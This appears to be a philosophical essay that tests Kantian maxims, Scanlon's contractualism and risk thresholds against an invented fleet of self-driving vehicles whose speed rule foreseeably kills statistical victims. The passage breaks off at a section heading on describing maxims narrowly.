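# Kantian maxims and contractualist principles as tests of general rules: foreseen statistical victims of an AI system's behaviour rule

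## Judging an act and judging a rule

In Kantian ethics and contractualism, two theories in moral philosophy, whether an act is right depends on a general rule. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, asked whether a person could will that everyone act on the rule she acts on herself. Contractualism here means the theory of the Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the rule that would permit the act. Neither philosopher thinks that an act is right simply because it brings about the best total result.

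A company with a fleet of self-driving vehicles decides once how fast they go down a residential street, and the vehicles then apply that decision millions of times. Here, a behaviour rule is the general rule by which a deployed system acts in every case of a given kind, and an execution is one application of that rule to one situation. A behaviour rule can be nearly harmless in each execution and still be almost certain to kill someone within the year, though nobody can say whom. Whether Kant's and Scanlon's tests handle such a rule better than judging each act separately depends on some distinctions that predate these systems.

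### Constraints, and harm that people foresee

Consequentialism, the main rival of deontology, holds that the right choice is whichever one brings about the best state of affairs. In a common example against it, called Transplant in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), a surgeon has five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save all five. If only the result counts, the surgeon should kill the healthy patient, but hardly anyone accepts this. Deontologists explain the reaction by saying that the surgeon is under a constraint, a prohibition that holds even when breaking it would produce a better total result.

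In *Deontological ethics*, McNaughton and Rawling (2011) note that deontologists disagree about how strict constraints are. Traditional Roman Catholic moral theology treats the ban on intentionally killing an innocent person as absolute. Other deontologists allow breaking a constraint when that is the only way to avert a catastrophe. On the familiar versions, a constraint also applies to each person's own conduct, so she may not kill one innocent person even to stop others from killing two.

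Deontologists disagree about what a constraint against killing covers. Some forbid aiming at a death, whether as an end or as a means. Others forbid causing a death but sometimes allow letting one happen. Still others start from the victim's rights and forbid using someone's body, labour or talents as a means without consent. These views agree about Transplant but disagree about cases in which a person causes a death that she neither wants nor needs.

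The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a version of the classic pair of examples for such cases, which comes from war. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's resolve, and a tactical bomber attacks a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. Even when the number of deaths is the same and equally certain, many people still judge that the terror bomber acts wrongly and that the tactical bomber may go ahead. The difference is that the terror bomber intends the deaths, while the tactical bomber only foresees them. If every civilian had left town the night before, the terror bomber's plan would have failed, but the tactical bomber's would have worked just as well.

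Philosophers and theologians call the principle behind this judgment the doctrine of double effect, and they usually trace it to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. In its usual formulations, the doctrine permits foreseen harm only if the act is acceptable in itself, the harm is neither the aim nor the means, and the good is weighty enough to justify the harm. A doctor may perhaps give a dying patient morphine to relieve severe pain, knowing that it will hasten death, but she may not treat kidney stones with a lethal dose, however sincerely she regrets the outcome. Michael Walzer, writing on the ethics of war, added that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to reduce it.

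The distinction between intending harm and foreseeing it is easiest to defend when the foreseen harm is uncertain. As certainty rises, critics such as Jonathan Bennett doubt that there is a distinction at all. Some deontologists partly agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontology describes versions of the theory on which a confident prediction of harm matters as much as an intention to cause it. So it matters how sure someone is that her action will lead to a death, and also what we take that action to be. With a rule that runs millions of times, there are at least two possibilities, since she could be applying the rule in one case or adopting it for all of them.

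In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling observed that the public will give generously for one sick girl's operation but barely react to news that, without a sales tax, worsening hospitals will let a few more people die. The girl is an identified life, and the future patients are statistical ones. The same distinction applies to harm. An identified victim is a particular person who the decision-maker knows, at the time of choice, will suffer. A statistical victim is someone whose death or injury the decision-maker expects from a rule but whom nobody can name in advance.

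Some statistical victims are eventually identified. When a bridge project kills a worker, his colleagues learn who he was. After a vaccination campaign, people may never know which children would have died without it, and on some views there is no fact about which ones would have. Philosophers disagree on whether these differences should affect what people may do. Some regard the preference for identified people as a bias, and others have tried to justify it.

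### Choosing a rule and carrying it out once

When someone asks whether conduct is justified, the question may be about a rule or about one application of it. The best-known statement of this point is by the philosopher John Rawls. His *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955) imagines a son who asks his father why J was put in jail yesterday. The father answers that J robbed the bank. When the son asks why people put other people in jail at all, the father answers that it protects good people from bad ones. The judge who sentences J looks back to what J did, while the legislator who sets up the system looks forward to what it will do for society.

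Rawls used this distinction to defend utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that aims at the greatest total welfare. E. F. Carritt had objected that a utilitarian must sometimes approve of hanging an innocent man to deter others. Rawls asked who would have the authority to do this. He then described an institution, which he named "telishment", whose officials may arrange the trial and condemnation of an innocent person whenever they think it serves society. The single hanging seemed beneficial, but the rule that would permit it does not, because nobody could tell whether a convict was guilty or merely useful, or be sure of not being next.

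Rawls's argument applies partly to behaviour rules. An engineer who sets the speed for a whole fleet is in a position like the legislator's, and one trip resembles one sentence in court. But Rawls was writing about practices, such as games and trials, in which the rules create the roles and moves. A judge cannot pass sentence without the rules of criminal law, whereas people can drive down a street without any particular speed rule, so the existence of a speed rule does not by itself settle how someone should act under it. Judging the rule instead of the act also does not always count for or against sacrificing a few people. Rawls found that telishment looked worse as an institution than as a single act. Whether a speed rule looks better or worse than the individual trips made under it depends on what one counts as a reason against the rule, which is the question Kant and Scanlon address.

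Kant and Scanlon both seem to have put rules first from the beginning. Kant located the moral quality of an act in the agent's maxim, the principle on which she acts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontology contrasts this with judging the act mainly by its effects on others. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, makes the rightness of an act depend on whether people can justify the principles that would permit it, and explains that by principles he means "what Kant calls maxims". If both philosophers already judge rules, a behaviour rule is the sort of thing their tests examine. The claim under examination is that a person applying either test would therefore look at the rule over its whole run, deaths included, and could not lose sight of those deaths by considering one trip at a time.

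The rival view is act-focused deontology. Its defenders apply moral constraints, such as the one against killing, to each act separately. On this view a rule is only a summary of many acts, and it is permissible if each of them is. But choosing a rule is also an act. The engineer acts once, when she sets the speed, and the fleet then carries out the rule millions of times. An act-focused deontologist has to say which of these the constraint applies to.

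There are reasons to doubt that the claim is entirely true. Scanlon's formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* quotes from his 1998 book, begins "An act is wrong if", so principles are used to judge individual acts. Scanlon's interpreters also do not agree that a maxim and a principle are the same thing. Salomon (2024), in *Maxim and Principle Contractualism*, takes a principle to be a rule for everyone and a maxim to be one person's policy or, if she has no settled policy, the principle underlying her particular decision. A maxim of that last kind might be very narrow. Salein (2025), in *Leaving Principle Contractualism Behind?*, treats the focus on principles as the traditional reading of contractualism, but there is also act contractualism, on which people reject or accept single acts directly.

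### The fleet case

The fleet case is an invented example with round numbers. A town has 1 million residents, and a fleet of self-driving vehicles makes 10 million trips a year there, ten for each resident. The operator must choose one behaviour rule for the speed of every vehicle. Under the fast rule, the vehicles kill 10 residents a year on average, and every resident faces the same risk. Under the slow rule, they kill nobody, but each resident spends 6 more hours a year travelling, or 36 minutes more per trip.

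| | Fast rule | Slow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths a year | 10 | 0 |
| Chance that one trip kills a resident | 1 in 1 million | 0 |
| Chance that a given resident dies this way in a year | 1 in 100,000 | 0 |
| Extra travel time for each resident in a year | 0 | 6 hours |
| Extra travel time for the whole town in a year | 0 | 6 million hours |

An average of 10 deaths does not yet show how certain it is that anybody will die. To work that out, suppose that the trips are independent of one another and that no trip kills more than one person. Any single trip then passes without a death with probability 0.999999. A whole year passes without a death only if all 10 million trips do, so one multiplies 0.999999 by itself 10 million times:

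(1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ e^−10 ≈ 0.000045

The chance of at least one death in the year is about 99.995%. A town that kept the fast rule could expect about one year in 22,000 without a death.

The assumption that the deaths are independent matters. If the same 10 deaths came five at a time, in an average of two crashes a year, the chance of a year without any would be e^−2, or about 13.5%. In the fleet case the deaths happen one at a time, so for practical purposes the operator knows that the fast rule will kill.

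For any single trip, however, the right prediction is that everyone will arrive safely, because 9,999,990 of the 10 million trips in an average year kill nobody. The risk to a single resident is also low. Her chance of dying under the fast rule is 1 in 100,000 this year and about 1 in 1,250 over 80 years.

The operator who picks the fast rule does not intend the deaths, because they do not make journeys shorter. Residents would save the same 6 hours in a year that happened to have none. She does foresee deaths, although she cannot foresee one on any particular trip. The victims are statistical when she chooses, but they can be identified by the end of the year. Under the slow rule, about ten people a year survive who would otherwise have died, and nobody will ever know who they are.

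The 6 million hours come to 600,000 for each death avoided, or about 68 years of continuous time. The theories differ on whether anyone may add up small losses across a million people and weigh the total against a life.

In a similar case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism, a driver who has done nothing wrong hits and kills Bob, who is walking his dog and has benefited all his life from his own and others' driving. The fleet case adds numbers to this kind of story and replaces many drivers' separate decisions with one. It has less in common with the collision dilemmas that dominate popular discussion of self-driving cars, such as Patrick Lin's example of a car on a cliff road that meets a school bus in its lane. In those dilemmas somebody is about to die whatever the car does, whereas nobody in the fleet case is in danger until the operator chooses the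 fast rule.

Three variations change one feature each.

Suppose the whole risk of the fast rule falls on 10,000 residents of certain streets, and the operator knows which streets. The average is still 10 deaths a year and the chance of at least one is still about 99.995%, but each of these residents now runs a risk of 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the original figure, and the other 990,000 run none. The operator could write to everyone at risk by name but still could not say which of them will die, so the victims are still statistical.

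In another variation, everyone again faces the same 1 in 100,000 risk, but some residents never use the fleet. They might be hit while crossing the road, and the fast rule saves them no time. The same entry on contractualism describes a similar case, in which debris from a passing aeroplane kills Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and wants nothing to do with air travel. The case raises the question of whether people have accepted the risk they face. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on double effect discusses this question for cars, asking whether drivers, unlike pedestrians on a pavement, have taken on a risk simply by driving.

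In the last variation, a vehicle has detected one pedestrian ahead and will hit and kill her if it keeps to the speed that the fast rule prescribes. Braking would save her and make the passenger a little late. She is an identified victim, although the engineer who set the speed months earlier had never heard of her. Frances Kamm drew a comparable contrast with ambulances. In one of her cases, a city lets them speed to hospital, which saves five patients for every pedestrian killed. In the other, it also forbids the drivers to brake for a pedestrian they can see whenever the five patients would die from the delay. Unlike Kamm's patients, the passenger in the fleet case would lose only some minutes.

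## Act-by-act constraints and many small risks

A ban on killing plainly covers aiming a loaded gun at someone and firing, but it is much less clear whether it covers a car journey that will almost certainly kill nobody. Every trip in the fleet case is such a journey, so an act-focused deontologist needs an account of risk before she can judge the fast rule.

### A threshold for risk

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, imagines a driver who could save days by driving his truck across farmland where children often run about, too short for him to see from the cab. He may not do this to sell his wheat sooner. But suppose the truck is carrying food to a town in a famine, and it is harvest time, when a strictly enforced rule keeps the children off the fields. He cannot be certain the fields are empty, yet it seems he ought to drive across them.

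A deontologist has to say how the probability of killing someone affects whether an act is permissible. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, explains why the extreme answers fail. A constraint against any act with some chance of killing would forbid nearly everything, while a constraint only against acts that are certain to kill would forbid almost nothing. The remaining option is a threshold. If the chance that an act will kill is above the threshold, the constraint forbids the act whatever good it would do, just as if the death were certain. If the chance is below it, the act is permissible if it does enough good.

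Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, cites eight works published between 1989 and 2018 for the idea that absolutists can handle risk by ignoring small enough chances of violating a duty. The idea fits ordinary judgments about driving. A woman who drives carefully to the shops runs a minute risk of killing a pedestrian and does nothing wrong, but it would be wrong of her to drive there with a windscreen she could not see through. A driver still needs a reason to run even a small risk.

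### Ten trips or eleven

If the threshold for the fleet case is 1 in 100,000 per act, one trip under the fast rule falls below it because the trip carries only a tenth of that risk. If saving 36 minutes is reason enough to impose the risk, each of the 10 million trips is permissible.

Now count several trips as a single act. The chance that at least one of *n* trips kills somebody is

1 − 0.999999^n

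For ten trips this comes to a shade under 1 in 100,000. For eleven it is over.

| What counts as one act | Chance that it kills someone | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| One trip | 1 in 1 million | No |
| Ten trips | Just under 1 in 100,000 | No |
| Eleven trips | About 1 in 91,000 | Yes |
| One day of the fleet (about 27,400 trips) | About 2.7% | Yes |
| One year of the fleet | About 99.995% | Yes |

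The fleet makes a trip about every three seconds, so it exceeds the threshold in roughly 35 seconds. Raising the threshold to 1 in 100 would only delay this to a little under nine hours. To keep the risk for a whole year under 1 in 100,000, the vehicles would have to be so safe that the fleet killed an average of one person every 100,000 years. Each trip could then have only about a 1 in a trillion chance of killing someone, a million times lower than under the fast rule.

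The same theory therefore allows each trip but forbids the year's trips taken together. The threshold does not determine whether to assess trips individually or as a group. An act-focused deontologist might answer that an act is whatever someone decides on at one time. The operator decides once, so the constraint forbids the fast rule, along with almost any rule under which real vehicles would move. But if the software required her to approve each trip separately, she would make 10 million choices, each well under the threshold, and the same ten people would die.

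### Two skiers

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, used this sort of case to argue against thresholds altogether. In their example, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. They assume an absolutist would allow the shot if the skier is doing this on purpose and forbid it if he is not. Nobody can be sure which it is. Suppose, for illustration, the absolutist sets her threshold at a 5% chance of killing an innocent person.

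1. The chance that the skier is innocent is 4%. That is below the threshold and the shot saves ten lives, so it is permissible to shoot him.
2. Another skier, on another slope, is about to bury ten other people. The chance that he is innocent is also 4%, and it is independent of anything about the skier on the first slope. It is permissible to shoot him too.
3. The chance that both skiers are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92.2%. So someone who shoots both has a 7.8% chance of killing at least one innocent person.
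4. Since 7.8% is above the threshold, it is impermissible to shoot both.

Under the theory, each shot is permissible but the pair is not, even though the pair consists only of those two shots. A marksman who follows the theory one shot at a time therefore ends up doing something it prohibits.

Huemer thinks many absolutists would not accept the assumption about the skier, so he moves the argument to criminal trials, where the ban on knowingly punishing the innocent is much less controversial. He also states the principle that thresholds violate: if it is all right to do A whether or not one does B, and all right to do B whether or not one does A, then it is all right to do both. The "whether or not" clauses exclude cases such as a bomb that can be made safe by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire but goes off if both are cut. There, cutting one wire changes what cutting the other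 will do, whereas shooting one skier changes nothing about the other.

The same problem arises outside deontology, in any theory that ranks one kind of reason above any amount of another. Derek Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Huemer imagines a donor with $20,000 who can help the poor or support two struggling artists at $10,000 each. Each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is just under the threshold at which it would take priority over helping the poor. On such a theory, each gift is a mistake considered alone, but the donor ought to make both when they are considered together.

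A defender of thresholds could also apply the threshold to series of acts, so that one more act is wrong if it pushes the running total over. Huemer replies by imagining a court that convicts only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the threshold. Even at that standard, about 1,000 convictions could reach the threshold, and a large society holds millions of trials. It is also unclear whose acts count toward the total. If everyone's do, the standard of proof rises whenever any jury convicts, and if only the agent's own do, a juror who has convicted people before may need more certainty than the juror sitting next to her.

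The fleet case has the same difficulty. If a million residents each drove themselves on ten trips a year, at the same risk per trip, none of them would exceed the threshold, and ten people would still die. A single operator running the same trips would exceed it in 35 seconds. The town could get around the limit by licensing a million companies to run ten trips each. An act-focused deontologist could reply that the number of agents matters, because the operator knows that her own conduct will kill and no driver knows this about his. That seems right about blame, but it is hard to see why the ten who die would be wronged if one operator ran the trips and not if residents drove themselves.

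Lazar's *In dubious battle* also rejects a threshold for killing under uncertainty, which he compares to the criminal courts' "beyond a reasonable doubt", and considers fitting deontology into decision theory instead. Others defend constraints against this whole line of criticism. Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* argues that the debate has conflated several types of non-consequentialism, which face different formal limits.

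Huemer recommends that we stop treating any constraint as infinitely weighty. On his proposal, the reason against killing has a large but finite weight, W, and a chance *p* of killing counts as *p* × W. Assessing acts one at a time or together then gives the same result. In the fleet case, we can measure W in hours of travel. One trip saves 0.6 hours and its risk counts as a millionth of W, so it is justified if W is below 600,000 hours. The whole year saves 6 million hours and its risk counts as ten times W, so it is justified on the same condition.

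This is the neatest solution available, but however high the deontologist sets W, enough minutes saved across enough people will justify ten deaths. Many deontologists hold constraints partly to rule that out.

### A threshold for each person

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch answered Smith and Jackson in 2008. They kept the threshold but applied it to each potential victim and not to each act. As Tenenbaum reports their reasoning, a constraint rests on a claim that some particular person has. Jane has a claim not to be killed, and so does Barry, but there is no further person, Jane-or-Barry, with a claim of her own. Risks to different people therefore do not add up. Each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, neither faces a risk over the threshold of being wrongly shot, and the marksman may shoot both. Similarly, a court system will almost certainly punish somebody innocent, but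 the risk to any one person is small. (Contractualists have their own version of this dispute, about whether to discount a person's complaint by its probability.)

In the fleet case, each of the million residents faces a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year under the fast rule. This risk equals the threshold, and the constraint forbids only risks above it, so it does not forbid the rule even though ten people will die.

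In the variation with the known streets, each resident of those streets faces a 1 in 1,000 risk. This is a hundred times the threshold, so the constraint forbids the rule, although no more people die than in the original case. The two verdicts have some plausibility, because people who live on the dangerous streets can object that the operator has concentrated the whole town's risk on them, and nobody in the original case has a similar objection.

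But the chance that one particular trip kills a particular resident of the known streets is only about 1 in 10 billion, far below the threshold. The risk to her exceeds the threshold only after about 100,000 trips, which takes the fleet a little under four days. Someone who judged one trip at a time would have no objection to the rule, even on her behalf. So to protect her, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch's view has to add up the risk the fleet imposes on her over time, rather than judge each act alone.

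Once the view adds up risk across trips, it needs a period to add it over, and the counting problem returns. Under the original fast rule, each resident's risk is at the threshold over one year, twice the threshold over two years, and about eighty times the threshold over 80 years. Huemer grants that a per-person threshold is some progress, since acts that impose repeated risks on the same person are rarer than acts that spread risk across many people. But a fleet that serves one town every day routinely imposes repeated risks on the same people.

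He has a more serious objection. Suppose the threshold is 10% and a soldier can end a just war either by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or by having a computer pick one of ten enemy cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people. Each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a 10% risk, so the per-person threshold forbids the shot and allows the missile.

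The fleet operator could do something similar. She divides the town into 100 districts of 10,000 people, and at the start of the year the software secretly picks one district and concentrates all the danger there. Before the draw, each resident's risk is 1/100 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 100,000, the same as under the original fast rule. So a view that forbids the known-streets rule seems to allow the secret draw, although ten people still die on average and one district still bears the whole risk. A defender could insist that the chosen district's risk is 1 in 1,000 as soon as the software has picked it, but the verdict would then depend on the software's records rather than on what the operator can know.

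### Killing, endangering and trivial risk

Tenenbaum objects to the per-person view with the case of a man who wants to drive to a shop for running shoes. Officials tell him that driving his car will release a virus. At any moment exactly one person in the world is not immune to it, and it will spread until it reaches and kills that person. Each of 7 billion people faces a risk of about 1 in 7 billion, but within the hour somebody will almost certainly be dead. Surely he may not drive to the shop. A defender of the per-person view can say that shoes are not a good enough reason, since even a risk under the threshold needs one. But that reply weighs the shoes against a whole death, while each person faces only a tiny risk of dying. To count a whole death, the defender has to add up risks across people whose claims the view keeps separate.

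Tenenbaum argues that both sides are wrong to rely on what he calls the multiplicative model, in which rightness depends on a probability multiplied by a value. An ordinary threshold is an instance of this model, since it multiplies the seriousness of a wrong by its probability and forbids any act for which the product exceeds a cutoff. Multiplying makes sense for an investor who wants the highest return, or for a consequentialist. It is less clear what the product would mean to a deontologist, who is not trying to maximize anything. If lying is wrong because it expresses disrespect, it does not follow that a one-in-ten chance of telling a lie expresses a tenth as much disrespect.

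Tenenbaum proposes that killing someone, endangering someone and imposing a trivial risk are different kinds of act, with a rule for each. One may not kill, may endanger a life only to secure a very significant good, and may impose trivial risks to secure small goods. These kinds do not correspond exactly to the probability of death. Tenenbaum says he is such a poor shot that a man might be more likely to die as a passenger in his car than as the target of a few shots from ten metres, yet only the shooting counts as endangering him.

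This still leaves the question of how to count risks, which Tenenbaum addresses. In his example, dividing a risk among several guns does not make it permissible. He may not shoot at Mary with a six-chamber revolver that holds four bullets, which has a two-in-three chance of firing. He also may not use six revolvers with one bullet each, which gives about a 66.5% chance that at least one fires. Nor may he use 220 guns with 200 chambers and one bullet each. Each trigger pull has only a 0.5% chance of firing, but the total chance is still about 67%.

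So he accepts that a series of acts can be wrong even when each act, taken alone, would be permissible, which Huemer's principle rules out. He regards this as an advantage of his view. In one of his examples, an office worker brings his dog to work. One of the worker's colleagues is severely allergic, though he does not know which one, and the dog would harm her only if the two were stuck together for a long time in a broken lift. The risk is trivial, so the worker may bring the dog. Then he gets a new job operating the lift, and rides up and down with the dog all day. Each ride is as safe as before, but sooner or later the lift will break down with her inside. Before the new job, he could have told her that the harm was a tragic coincidence, but he can no longer say that.

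Tenenbaum thinks that people reason in the same way about their own safety. Someone might sensibly cycle through bad traffic to a concert but, after taking a job at the concert hall, decide against cycling there every day for ten years, even though the risk per ride is the same. On his account, having a general policy is itself an act, different from the acts that fall under it, and someone who knows she has one cannot choose to consider only the next ride.

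The fleet operator resembles the man in the lift. She cannot call the tenth death of the year a coincidence, since she expected about ten. But Tenenbaum does not conclude that every policy that will kill people is wrong. Nearly any system of criminal courts will punish some innocent people, and he does not think this makes having courts wrong. He says that setting up a court system is an essentially different act from holding a trial, and that declaring war is a different act from fighting a battle. Firing 220 guns at Mary, however, is just shooting at her in stages.

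It is hard to say which of these choosing a speed resembles. Tenenbaum remarks that the ends of declaring war are not the ends of any particular battle. The fast rule does badly by that standard, because it has the same end as each trip, a shorter journey. But running transport for a town of a million people looks a good deal like running a public institution. Tenenbaum's article gives no general test for telling the two apart, so his view does not settle whether the fast rule is permissible.

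### The person in front of the car

The act-focused view does much better with a driver who sees a woman in the road and knows that he will kill her unless he brakes. An ordinary threshold and a threshold for each person both forbid him to drive on, since the chance of killing her is close to 1. On Tenenbaum's view he would be knowingly killing her, which breaks the rule against killing even if he foresees her death without wanting it. It makes no difference that he has driven safely for years, or that drivers who never braked would together save a great many hours. Nor does it matter how many people have already died on the roads that day, though it would if we kept a running total of everyone's risks.

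The view also explains why we treat a careful driver differently when a child runs out too late for him to stop. He has killed the child and may owe the family an apology or compensation, but he had taken reasonable care and knew of no danger to the child. The engineer who set the fleet's speed doesn't have this excuse, because she expected the deaths. She also doesn't have the other driver's chance to brake, because she will be nowhere near the street when the deaths happen.

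## What a Kantian maxim is, and whether it is a policy

An act-focused deontologist has to say whether the fleet's 10 million trips are one act or many, and her theory gives her no way to decide. Kant's test applies to the maxim behind an act, and an operator who sets one speed for every vehicle seems to have one maxim for all the trips. Whether this avoids the problem depends on what a maxim is. Kant wrote very little about that, and his readers interpret the term differently, so they disagree about what he would be judging if he judged the fast rule.

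### Kant's definition

Kant defines "maxim" twice in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), both times in a footnote. In the first, he calls a maxim "the subjective principle of the volition". It is subjective in that it belongs to the particular person who acts on it. He contrasts it with an objective principle, or practical law, on which everyone would act if reason fully controlled their desires. In the second footnote, he adds that a maxim contains a rule that reason fits to the person's condition, which often includes their ignorance and inclinations. A maxim is therefore the principle a person actually acts on, as opposed to a law, on which they ought to act.

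That tells us little. Mandle (2024), in *Maxims Responsibility and Causal Laws*, suggests that Kant may have thought his opening argument and examples had already made the idea of a maxim clear. In the best-known example, a man who needs money knows that he will never be able to repay a loan, and that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to repay it. His maxim, as Kant words it, is that when he believes himself short of money he will borrow and promise to repay, "although I know this will never happen".

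Commentators usually put maxims into a standard form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* gives it as "I will A in C in order to realize or produce E", where A is a type of act, C a type of circumstance and E an end. For the borrower, C is being short of money, A is borrowing on a false promise, and E is getting out of trouble. John Rawls, in lectures on the history of moral philosophy, added a clause beginning "unless", which lists the conditions under which the person would not do the act. Scharding (2016), in *Crafting Maxims*, leaves out the end and uses "In condition C, I do action A". Both the end and the "unless" clause matter for the fleet.

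### How general a maxim has to be

*Recent Work on Kantian Maxims II* (Gressis 2010) completes a survey of eight of the many views about what sort of thing fits this form. For the fleet case, the important disagreement is over how general a maxim must be.

Otfried Höffe and Rüdiger Bittner take maxims to be rules of life, broad principles that shape someone's conduct over years. A resolution never to let an insult go unavenged is a maxim in this sense, but a decision to have soup for lunch is not. Höffe (2009), in *Kant's Justification of the Role of Maxims in Ethics*, describes Kant's whole theory as an "ethic of maxims". On this reading, people often act without any maxim, though they ought to have one.

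Treating maxims as rules of life solves a small puzzle, which counts in favour of this view. Suppose I intend to dine at a friend's house at seven every Monday. If everybody did this, every host would be out, and nobody could dine with anyone. The plan seems to fail Kant's test, although nothing is wrong with it. If maxims are rules of life, the plan is a mere intention, too narrow to be tested.

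Onora O'Neill, Henry Allison and others use a wider notion, on which anyone who does something for a purpose acts on a maxim, whether or not she would ever do it again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also holds that all human willing rests on a maxim of pursuing some end by some means, though it also calls a maxim a "personal policy". An advantage of the wider notion is that it applies to one-off acts. A normally honest woman who tells one cruel lie has done something wrong, and a theory that examines maxims needs to find one behind her lie. Höffe and Bittner would have to look for a broader principle, such as sparing herself embarrassment at other people's expense, and she may not have one.

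Kant's own examples don't settle whether a maxim is a policy. Kahn (2024), in *Individual Maxim Tokens, not Abstract Maxim Types*, lists three that philosophers often discuss: making a lying promise to get some ready money, never helping anyone, and putting self-interest above the moral law. Someone could adopt and drop the first in an afternoon, but the last describes a person's whole character.

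Höffe and Bittner take maxims to be rules of life, and a speed for certain streets is hardly that. On their reading, the operator's maxim would have to be something wider, such as accepting small dangers to strangers for the sake of convenience. Kant's test would examine that outlook, and the fast rule would only be evidence of it. On O'Neill and Allison's reading, her choice of the fast rule has its own maxim, so the test applies to it directly. But a resident who drives to the shops once also has a maxim. On this reading, the test applies to policies when people have policies and to single decisions when they don't, so it gives policies no priority over acts.

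### Three things "policy" can mean

The word "policy" is ambiguous. To call a maxim a policy may mean only that it has a general form, so that it covers every case of a certain kind. It may mean that the person has a standing commitment to act this way over many cases. Or it may mean that she has chosen a rule by considering its total effects, as a legislator does. A behaviour rule for a fleet is normally a policy in all three senses, so it is easy to assume that a maxim is too.

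Every maxim has a general form. Kant's borrower is thinking about one loan, but his maxim is conditional and would cover any loan in the same circumstances. Kant also describes a man in despair whose maxim is to shorten his life when it threatens more ill than pleasure, and this maxim is general even though he can act on it only once. Richard McCarty, whose view Gressis discusses, takes a maxim to be the major premise of a piece of practical reasoning. The borrower's major premise is that he will promise falsely when he needs money, his minor premise is that he needs money now, and the conclusion is his action.

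Even so, Kant's test may not apply to a maxim in the abstract just because the maxim is general in form. Kahn imagines two people who each adopt the maxim of making a lying promise to get a car. Most Kantians, Rawls included, would test that maxim in the abstract and apply the result to both people. Kahn thinks we should test each person's own willing of the maxim and only then generalise. His main reason is Kant's wording, which tells you to act on maxims that *you* can will as laws, and what a person can will depends on what she believes. In one of his examples, someone who thinks a perpetual motion machine is possible can will to build one, but someone who thinks it is physically impossible cannot. If Kahn is right, two operators who adopt the same maxim and the same speed could get different verdicts because one of them sincerely believes the vehicles never kill.

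Dunn (2026), in *On Act-Types and Act-Tokens*, comes closer to the usual view. He argues that in Kant practical reason settles the moral status of types of act, while a separate capacity, practical judgment, picks out a particular act that belongs to the type. This view suits a behaviour rule better, since someone can assess the rule before any vehicle leaves the depot. Kahn's textual point is good, but it may make little difference in practice, because most of what an operator could will about a speed rule depends on facts that any competent operator would know.

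Only some maxims are standing commitments, though Kant sometimes writes as if they all were. He imagines a prudent person who makes it "into a habit" to promise only what he means to keep, and who might later "desert" this maxim when lying paid better. He could desert it only if he had held it for more than a moment. Another of Kant's characters lets his talents rust over years for the sake of an easy life. The borrower, however, has made no commitment to go on borrowing, and Kant tests his maxim in the same way. So maxims may often be standing commitments, but they need not be, unless Höffe and Bittner are right and the borrower has been badly described.

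On either reading, a maxim need not be a rule chosen with its total effects in view. Kant writes that a maxim that fails his test is wrong because it could not be part of a universal law, not because of the harm that might come to the agent or to other people. A person can include total effects in her maxim, as when a health minister resolves to adopt whichever vaccination schedule leads to the fewest deaths. But that is her choice, and another minister could have a maxim that leaves total effects out.

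Imagining that everyone acts on a maxim is different from adding up the total effects of one agent's own conduct. In the fleet case, one operator's vehicles kill about ten people a year even if nobody else acts as she does. When she applies the test, she imagines a world full of operators like her, and her maxim could pass in that world even if she paid no attention to those ten deaths.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant's theory still requires people to take the foreseeable effects of their actions seriously, especially when human dignity or the justice of institutions is at stake. But effects count only through a particular duty or the content of a maxim, not automatically because a maxim is a kind of policy.

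### The honest shopkeeper

Kant describes a merchant who charges everyone the same price, even a child. We cannot conclude that he is honest on principle, because a reputation for fair prices is good for trade in a busy town. Another merchant might charge the same prices because he thinks it wrong to cheat people. The two act alike but have different ends, and so different maxims. Scharding's shorter form would not show this difference unless the description of the act included the end.

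Kant's own point is that the self-interested merchant's act conforms with duty but has no moral worth. The example also raises a problem for using maxims to decide which acts are permissible. Suppose the merchant's real maxim is broader, to do whatever is most profitable. On most days this leads him to charge fair prices, but on a quiet day, with a confused tourist, it leads him to cheat. If that maxim fails Kant's test, he seems to act wrongly even when he sells a child a loaf at the normal price. Derek Parfit pressed this objection with what he called mixed maxims, on which it is sometimes wrong and sometimes permissible to act.

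The same can happen in the fleet case. One operator might choose the fast rule to give residents more time with their families, and another to beat a competitor to market. The vehicles move at the same speed and kill the same number of people, but the operators have different maxims, so Kant's test might give different results for them. A third operator might choose the slow rule only because she fears lawsuits, and would have chosen the fast rule in a town with weaker courts. We cannot find out whether the fleet may drive fast by learning which operator is in charge.

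A Kantian could reply that an act is permissible if a person could do it on some acceptable maxim. Fair pricing is then permissible whoever does it, and the greedy merchant's fault lies in his character. I think this is roughly the right view of the merchant, and it fits Kant's distinction between acting in conformity with duty and acting from duty. But it makes a different problem worse, because an ingenious person can find an acceptable-sounding maxim for nearly anything.

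### Describing a maxim narrowly

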